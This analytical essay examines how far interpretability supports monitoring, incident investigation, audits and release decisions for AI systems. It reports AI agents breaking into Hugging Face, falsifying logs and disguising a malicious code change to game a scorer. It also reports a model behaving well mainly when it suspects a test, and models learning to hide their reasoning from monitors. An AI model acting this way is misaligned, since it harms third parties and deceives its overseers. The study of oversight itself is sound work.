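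The larger obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose each of 100 components might change a score by 0.01 in either direction. If the changes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that cannot show why they cancel must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each matrix in a single attention head separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors in a network cancel.

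Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Other researchers' earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This is good evidence that proofs can expose a weak explanation, but the networks were still tiny.

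ARC, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, now hopes to estimate properties of networks that it cannot prove. Winer describes methods that calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on samples. Such a method can treat 100 small errors as unrelated, instead of assuming the worst case, unless there is evidence that they are related. ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights on random inputs, using less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy.

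ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has seen it cause one, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC would still need to handle the structure that training creates and the inputs that real users send, and to define good behaviour mathematically. Unlike a proof, an estimate can also be wrong. It will be too low if the method misses a hidden mechanism that makes errors occur together, which is the kind of case the estimate is meant to catch.

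### Changing aims at the laboratories

In April 2025, Amodei announced that Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A tool could meet this goal without showing that any model was safe. In the same essay, Amodei also wrote that researchers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they do not understand the mechanisms, and he hoped that they might one day block every trick for bypassing a model's restrictions. Ruling out harmful behaviour or blocking every such trick requires something much closer to a complete account of how the model works.

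Amodei based the deadline on how soon he thought the tools would be needed. He expected that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He also wrote that partial progress is useful, because each advance lets people find more of a model's problems.

Others had doubted for years that the ambitious version would work. One participant in the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that explanations still did not account for much of a model's performance, so the field was probably far from both complete understanding and practical use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that whatever someone wants to use interpretability for, another method would probably work better.

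Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, takes a position between these. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team but, writing in a personal capacity, argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Interpretability methods make mistakes, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is very hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around behavioural tests, and Nanda objects to treating interpretability as the one reliable alternative to them.

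Nanda wants developers to combine several imperfect defences, including interpretability. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a test of internals misses half. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 10%, so the test of internals is valuable even though nobody would trust it alone. One reader of Nanda's essay doubted that evidence from internals would convince anyone else that a model was deceptive. In that case, developers might find a problem and still fail to get others to act.

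Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour researchers should not expect to reduce to a few simple mechanisms. They add that a person cannot hold a description of a terabyte-sized model in mind. They prefer to work from the top down, studying how whole patterns of activations represent concepts and changing those patterns directly.

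This argument is much like Lillicrap and Kording's. It is persuasive against the hope that one person could understand an entire model, but less so against proofs, which need only limit what the unexplained parts can do. The top-down approach does not remove the asymmetry between finding a problem and ruling one out, because its patterns, like deception probes, may fail on kinds of lies that the researchers did not include in their examples.

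In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding, and that nearly complete understanding still seemed far off. They also say that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

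The break-in at Hugging Face was a case of this kind. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written. They had no access to the main model, so they could not have examined its activations even with better tools.

DeepMind's team mainly argues that too many researchers choose problems because they are interesting, even though powerful AI may arrive soon. The team does not claim that complete understanding is impossible, and it accepts that open-ended science may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It wants some researchers to keep trying, though its members disagree about how many.

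Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares complete understanding to using a debugger, a program that shows what is happening inside other software as it runs. Without one, a programmer has to add print statements and guess from their limited output. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models, so a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning.

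Gao's evidence of progress comes from models trained to have very few internal connections. The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John used 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. In Gao's models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. The circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, which sets everything outside them to its average value over general training text instead of over the one task.

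But these models are built to be easy to understand, so they do not show that anyone could explain an ordinary model this way. Gao expects that researchers can extend the method to existing models, and hopes eventually to have an understandable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Gao says every existing technique now scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao considers this good for measuring progress because it leaves so much room to improve, but it also means the field is far from ruling out a problem.

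A commenter on the essay objected that people cannot hold all the detail of an AI system in their heads. They might aim only to be able to answer any particular question about it, given enough time. But to be certain of even one answer, they would need to show that nothing else in the network invalidates it, which again takes all the detail. They could settle for a good argument instead of certainty, but then the ambitious aim begins to look like the pragmatic one. Another commenter replied that ambitious methods might still be harder for a model to evade during training, and might let developers correct the cause of a problem.

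Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on December 3, 2026. Most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about how much the company needs interpretability now. Investigators of recent incidents wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems in future.

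Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Amodei's deadline for detecting most problems is close, and a tool that could do so would presumably be good enough to rely on more heavily.

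The changes at DeepMind and Anthropic are strong evidence that complete understanding will not come in time for the next few models. They are much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because both teams were deciding how to use limited time. Interest in complete understanding continues elsewhere. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

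### Evidence that could change minds

Leo Gao's case would be much stronger if researchers explained a model the size of GPT-1, and the explanation passed causal scrubbing and correctly predicted failures on inputs nobody had tried. It would be weaker if several more years of work, much of it by AI agents, left scores on the strictest measures at zero. For proofs, the important question is whether the guarantee stays useful as networks get deeper. If it becomes worthless after two or three layers, there is little hope of a useful one for a model with a hundred.

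Hendrycks and Hiscott would have reason to reconsider if work on individual components uncovered a dangerous mechanism in a large model that top-down methods had missed. In early work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers have deliberately altered, and can be used to steer a model about as well as trained methods. But neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

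Nanda doubts the reliability of these tools partly because there are no confirmed cases of naturally deceptive models to test them on. If researchers had a large collection of such models, identified by some independent means, they could measure how many a tool misses. Pragmatic researchers in general should worry if a model passes all their tests and then does serious harm through a mechanism in the unexplained part of the model. If a simple probe could have caught the cause of the harm, that would instead support the pragmatic approach.

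Amodei's goal is harder to assess because nobody has said how to count "most model problems". A company could list every serious problem discovered by any means after a model's release, then check how many its interpretability tools had flagged beforehand. Flagging eight out of ten would be impressive. But the list would leave out undiscovered problems, so even ten out of ten would not show that the model had no others.

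## How much understanding each kind of oversight needs

Few people who oversee an AI system have to show that it has no faults. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it runs, and investigating incidents afterwards. A fourth task is deciding whether to release the model, using any findings from the other tasks. The four tasks require support for different claims, so a tool that is too weak for one may be good enough for another. The table gives a proposed minimum level of understanding for each.

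| Task | Claim to support | Least that evidence from internals must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | If the system misbehaves, someone will notice in time | Signal the behaviour, with error rates measured under the conditions of use |
| Investigation | This is what happened, and this is why | Favour one cause over the others that fit the records |
| Audit | The model will behave in use as it does in tests | Show whether its good behaviour depends on recognising a test |
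| Release | The risk is acceptable in this setting | Limit the chance that a serious fault has escaped every other check |

### Monitoring a running system

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind the behaviour. A probe is good enough if someone has measured its error rates on the kind of traffic it will meet, even if nobody knows why the activations it reads correlate with the behaviour. Those measurements go out of date when the developer updates the model or users start asking for different things. An explanation of why the probe works would help people judge when to stop trusting it, which is probably the best reason for a monitoring team to want one.

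Other evidence can often replace activations. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can read it. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read this text do better than monitors that see only a model's actions, and longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, calls the approach promising but imperfect and warns that it might be fragile.

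In the attack on Hugging Face, reading the agents' written reasoning would apparently have been enough. OpenAI estimates, in a report Henry quotes, that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but the transcripts make it believable. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning.

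The monitor was not running during the incident, so the failure had little to do with how well anyone understood the model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts coverage first among the claims a developer should be able to support, meaning that monitors run everywhere the company uses its own agents. The second claim is that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and the third is that people can trust the monitors.

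### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

During AISI's pre-release testing of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

One such property is how much a model has to write down to solve a problem. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. Lindsey reports that Anthropic saw a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2.

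Monitoring a model's chain of thought also depends on the model having little control over what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this weakness as reassuring, since a model that can't choose what goes into its reasoning can't easily leave out the incriminating parts. By December, AISI had found that newer models were better at omitting specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The testers had told the models to omit the content, so the result doesn't show how often models do this unasked.

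Both changes seem to come from ordinary ways of improving a model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models can reason more without writing if they predict text better or have certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent.

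How much this matters depends on how much thinking the misbehaviour takes. If a task is too hard for a model to do silently, some of the working will appear in the text, where a monitor can find it. A break-in that takes days probably still far exceeds the 40-minute limit. Deciding to misreport a test result takes a person a few seconds, so models could probably do that silently even under the old limit. The loss should therefore be greatest for moderately difficult schemes. This is a conjecture, because skill at maths problems may be a poor guide to skill at planning.

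Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output:

information = *H*(output) − *H*(output | reasoning)

*H* measures uncertainty, so the reward is high if the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative. With other models, the training helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But a monitor can predict an answer from the reasoning without learning the motive for it. For example, if a model writes "I will recommend the first supplier", a monitor can predict the recommendation but can't tell from that sentence that the model is ignoring a better offer.

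As a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors that read its activations have to be more accurate to provide the same protection. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 10% of bad actions and an activation probe misses 40%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. If the first monitor's miss rate rises to 50%, the pair misses 20%, and the probe's miss rate would have to fall to 8% to bring the total back to 4%. Some probes for misuse come close to an 8% miss rate on certain kinds of request, but probes for deception are much less accurate.

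### Investigating an incident

Investigators have to support several increasingly difficult claims. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks they should answer. Some are about events, such as which models took part and which safeguards were active. Others are about the agents' reasoning, including whether they tried to deceive people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last are about whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its cause.

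METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how much investigators can learn without examining a model's internals. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board on which the agents coordinated the attack. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

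The agents' written reasoning explained an attack that would have been baffling from their actions alone. Each agent had to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, and could apparently have passed by submitting them. Instead, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Their reasoning shows that they hoped to find out how the scorer worked, and that they believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. METR believes OpenAI had never set up such a check.

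This is good evidence of motive, partly because the agents did not seem to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. It would be stronger if people had read all of that reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. These agents made mistakes and often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that some of its analysis agents had lied.

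For some questions the transcripts were not enough. METR does not know why the attackers thought the scorer would ignore their reasoning, and it offers several possibilities:

- OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, and the agents may have had this in mind.
- Their training may have made them unconcerned about scorers reading it.
- They may have got the idea from the benchmark's paper or other background knowledge.

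All of these explanations fit the records, so this is the problem of identifiability again. If the idea came from the paper, changing the benchmark might be enough, but if it came from training, the same agents would probably carry it into other tasks. Investigators could test the first possibility by running the agents without the paper, and the others by comparing versions of the model from different stages of training. Interventions on activations might also help, but all of these tests require a model that investigators can run.

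METR could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution is understandable for a model that had just attacked another company, but recomputing a model's activations from an exact transcript requires running the model. A developer that wants to know the cause of an incident should therefore keep a copy available under tight security.

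Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in investigating the company's own incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude models and an incident during AISI's testing. Anthropic's researchers can examine the model directly, which METR could not do at OpenAI, but they are investigating their own employer. A developer could combine the two approaches by letting outside investigators run its interpretability tools.

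Investigators may not need to trace how a model planned an action to find out what it was thinking at the time. Suppose a model attacks a real server during a security test. It might have mistaken the server for part of the test, or recognised it as real and attacked anyway. To tell these apart, investigators need a direction in the activations that separates real from simulated settings in cases where they know what the model had good reason to believe. They can check where the activations fell along that direction just before the attack, then shift them toward "real" and see whether the model stops. If it does, and shifts in random directions do not have the same effect, the result would support the explanation that the model mistook the server for part of the test.

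Examining a model's internals would probably be most useful once investigators know from the text where to look. METR's transcripts are far too long for anyone to read a natural language autoencoder's description of every token, but an investigator could analyse the few hundred tokens before an agent decided to join the attack.

### Auditing a model before release

A tool that only suggests where a fault might be can be wrong quite often, because auditors can check its suggestions by other means. Auditors need more insight to decide whether to believe a good test result. Audits before release consist largely of tests, and the results are useful only if the model will behave the same way with real users.

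Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of internals contributing to this decision. The model behaved worse once researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Henry, citing the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), writes that before the researchers intervened, Claude took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80 of them that it suspected a test.

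The researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing simple pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it expressed suspicion less often. With some directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though in most settings the rate was between 0% and 5%. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

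Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the original result. If the unsteered model had really misbehaved in 8% of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 would be

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,000. The auditors could not have settled the matter by looking only at the scenarios in which Claude voiced no suspicion. There were fewer than 20 of these, and a model that misbehaves 8% of the time has at least a 19% chance of getting through that many without a fault. Claude may also have suspected some of them without mentioning it.

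The result has at least two possible explanations. Claude may behave well because it thinks someone is watching. Anthropic's researchers think instead that the model was not scheming, and that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles. Which explanation is right matters for deciding how to retrain the model, but under either one, the original 0% is a poor forecast of how Claude would behave in a realistic situation that it did not recognise as a test.

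Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour by pushing the activations into states that the model would not normally reach. The random directions only partly control for this, because a random direction is unlikely to affect the same mechanisms as a chosen one. The true rate could therefore be lower than 8%. Even the steered model's highest rate was no higher than its predecessor's, which was about 11%. The audit is consistent with either a large or a small improvement, and rules out only a confident claim that the problem had gone.

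The auditors needed little insight to learn this. They needed a direction that changed whether Claude recognised a test, a control, and a set of scenarios to rerun, but had no circuit for the misbehaviour or complete account of how Claude recognises a test. They also needed the weights, so an outside auditor who could only send the model messages could not have done this. That auditor could instead make the tests more realistic, for example by copying the files, errors and interruptions of ordinary work. This may get harder as models get better at detecting what is missing.

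Henry knows of only one published success of this kind on a frontier model. The researchers already suspected that test recognition was a problem, because it had come up in Claude's output, and they had scenarios that tempted Claude to misbehave. The method would not have revealed a hidden aim that none of the scenarios involved. Tools that search for unknown aims often fail to find even those that researchers have deliberately planted.

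### Deciding whether to release a model

A developer that wants to release a model has to argue that the risk is acceptable, usually without being able to measure it directly. In other industries where failures can kill people, engineers often make this kind of argument in a safety case. A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a particular setting, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and supports each with evidence, so a reader can see which evidence the conclusion depends on.

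How much insight a safety case needs depends on its argument. Suppose the claim is that a coding agent will not sabotage a company's software. The developer might argue that the agent is unable to, which requires tests of its abilities and almost no insight into its internals, unless it might be underperforming on purpose. Or the developer might argue that monitors would catch the sabotage in time, which requires reliable error rates. If neither argument works, the developer has to argue that the agent would not attempt sabotage. This requires the most insight because it is a claim about everything the model might do. The first argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable, and the second becomes harder as their written reasoning becomes less informative. The loss of informative reasoning is a problem for OpenAI, whose researchers describe monitorability as a core pillar of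 the company's safety cases.

For a release decision, the last gains in confidence can matter more than the first. Suppose auditors initially estimate a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, their test has a specificity of 95%, and the company will release the model only if a clean result lowers that estimate below 1%.

| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result | Release? |
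|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | No |
| 90% | 2.6% | No |
| 97% | 0.8% | Yes |

Raising the sensitivity from 30% to 90% is a great scientific advance, but only the further rise to 97% changes the decision. A monitoring team would benefit from every step of the first increase, because each extra case it catches prevents harm.

Two weaker tests together can also get the chance below 1%. If the test with 90% sensitivity and a second one with 70% both found nothing, the chance would be about 0.8%, provided that their errors were unrelated. Combining tests this way is the most promising use of a mediocre tool for reading internals, but it requires evidence that the tool's errors are unrelated to those of the other tests. Researchers cannot yet measure any such test's sensitivity to hidden aims that arise naturally, let alone how far its errors overlap with another test's.

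### Showing that someone understands the argument

A safety case can be sound and still do little good if the person who signs it does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is becoming more likely. In the past, people generally came to understand a system while writing a good safety case for it. Now companies work under great time pressure, and AI systems can produce documents that look coherent but that nobody has thought through.

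Barrett and colleagues propose that developers document understanding separately from safety. They want a decision maker to understand the decision itself, the choice of how to frame it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system is safe. One document, the Understanding Basis, sets out why the available understanding is sufficient. It has to show that:

- the argument is consistent and supports its conclusion
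- the argument rests on facts and evidence
- its simplifications are true enough for the decision
- it agrees with what others know, or explains why it does not

The third requirement comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose work gives the method its definition of understanding. Barrett and colleagues use the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications and models that are not strictly true but are good enough for the purpose. The idea suits interpretability well, because nearly every explanation of a network contains such simplifications. For example, researchers often assume that a network stores each concept as a direction in its activations, though they know this is not always true. The assumption may be good enough for a monitor, because someone can measure the monitor's errors without relying on the assumption. A claim that a model has no representation of some dangerous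 plan needs stronger support, since the model might store the plan in another way.

Treating two tests as independent is another such simplification. If each test misses 20% of faulty models, the two together could miss anywhere from none to 20%, and would miss 4% if they were independent. A company that can tolerate missing 10% cannot assume independence, because the real figure could be twice its limit. It has to show that the second test catches at least half of the faulty models that the first one misses. A company that can tolerate missing 25% does not need to know how much the tests overlap, because together they cannot miss more than 20%.

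The main claim of a second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, is that the person making the decision understands enough to decide on the basis of the first document. The evidence would come from tests of five abilities (explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising) on each of the four things the person has to understand. The person also lists what they don't understand and says whether it matters. An honest list is valuable because nobody who signs off on a large network understands all of it, and the list shows which parts the person is taking on trust.

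Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. One was an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for workplaces shared with people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for part of this problem, and found that documenting their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. For instance, they found timing problems in a claim about taking the agent out of service. The company might be slow to respond to an alarm, the agent's abilities might grow in the meantime, and some of its code might already be in products that customers had bought.

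The other case was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It was meant as a hard test of the method, because the stakes are extremely high and there is little to measure. Simplifications turned up here too, but support for the argument had to come from theory instead of measurements on a system. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that an inability to understand highly advanced AI could itself be useful for a decision maker to understand. An empty entry under "mechanism" would then be a reason to delay or restrict a release.

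These trials show that people can fill in the documents and that doing so can expose weak points, but not that the documents lead to better decisions. The researchers assessed their own method, one company was fictional, and nobody took the tests meant to check whether a decision maker understood. The obvious next step is to give executives those tests before a real release.

### Turning insight into a requirement

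A government or company might want to require a minimum level of understanding before anyone may release a model. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI says it wants to help establish good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, and does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

Requiring developers to explain some percentage of a model would be a bad rule, because the percentage depends on what they count and a dangerous mechanism could be in the unexplained part. A limit on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning would be easier to measure. It would also serve the principle that O'Keefe and Winter (2026) defend in *Suspicious Minds*, that AI must not gain capability at the expense of scrutability. But OpenAI's researchers found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out simply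 by getting better at predicting text. A strict limit would therefore restrict general ability too, which some people would welcome and most developers would resist.

Attaching the requirement to a claim would be more practical. A standard for monitors might require a developer to catch at least 90% of attempts to tamper with a program's tests while flagging no more than 0.1% of honest work. Outsiders would measure both rates on the model the company runs, and again after each update. The developer could meet the standard by reading activations, written reasoning or actions, so the rule would not depend on which of these stays informative. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer to check such claims. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

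No comparable standard is possible yet for hidden aims, because it would need a set of models known to have acquired such aims naturally. Until researchers have one, a rule could require developers to report which faults they planted, how they planted them, how many their tools found, and whether the model's behaviour changed when they suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. This information would let a regulator judge how far to trust an audit that found no hidden aims, though it would not establish that the model was safe.
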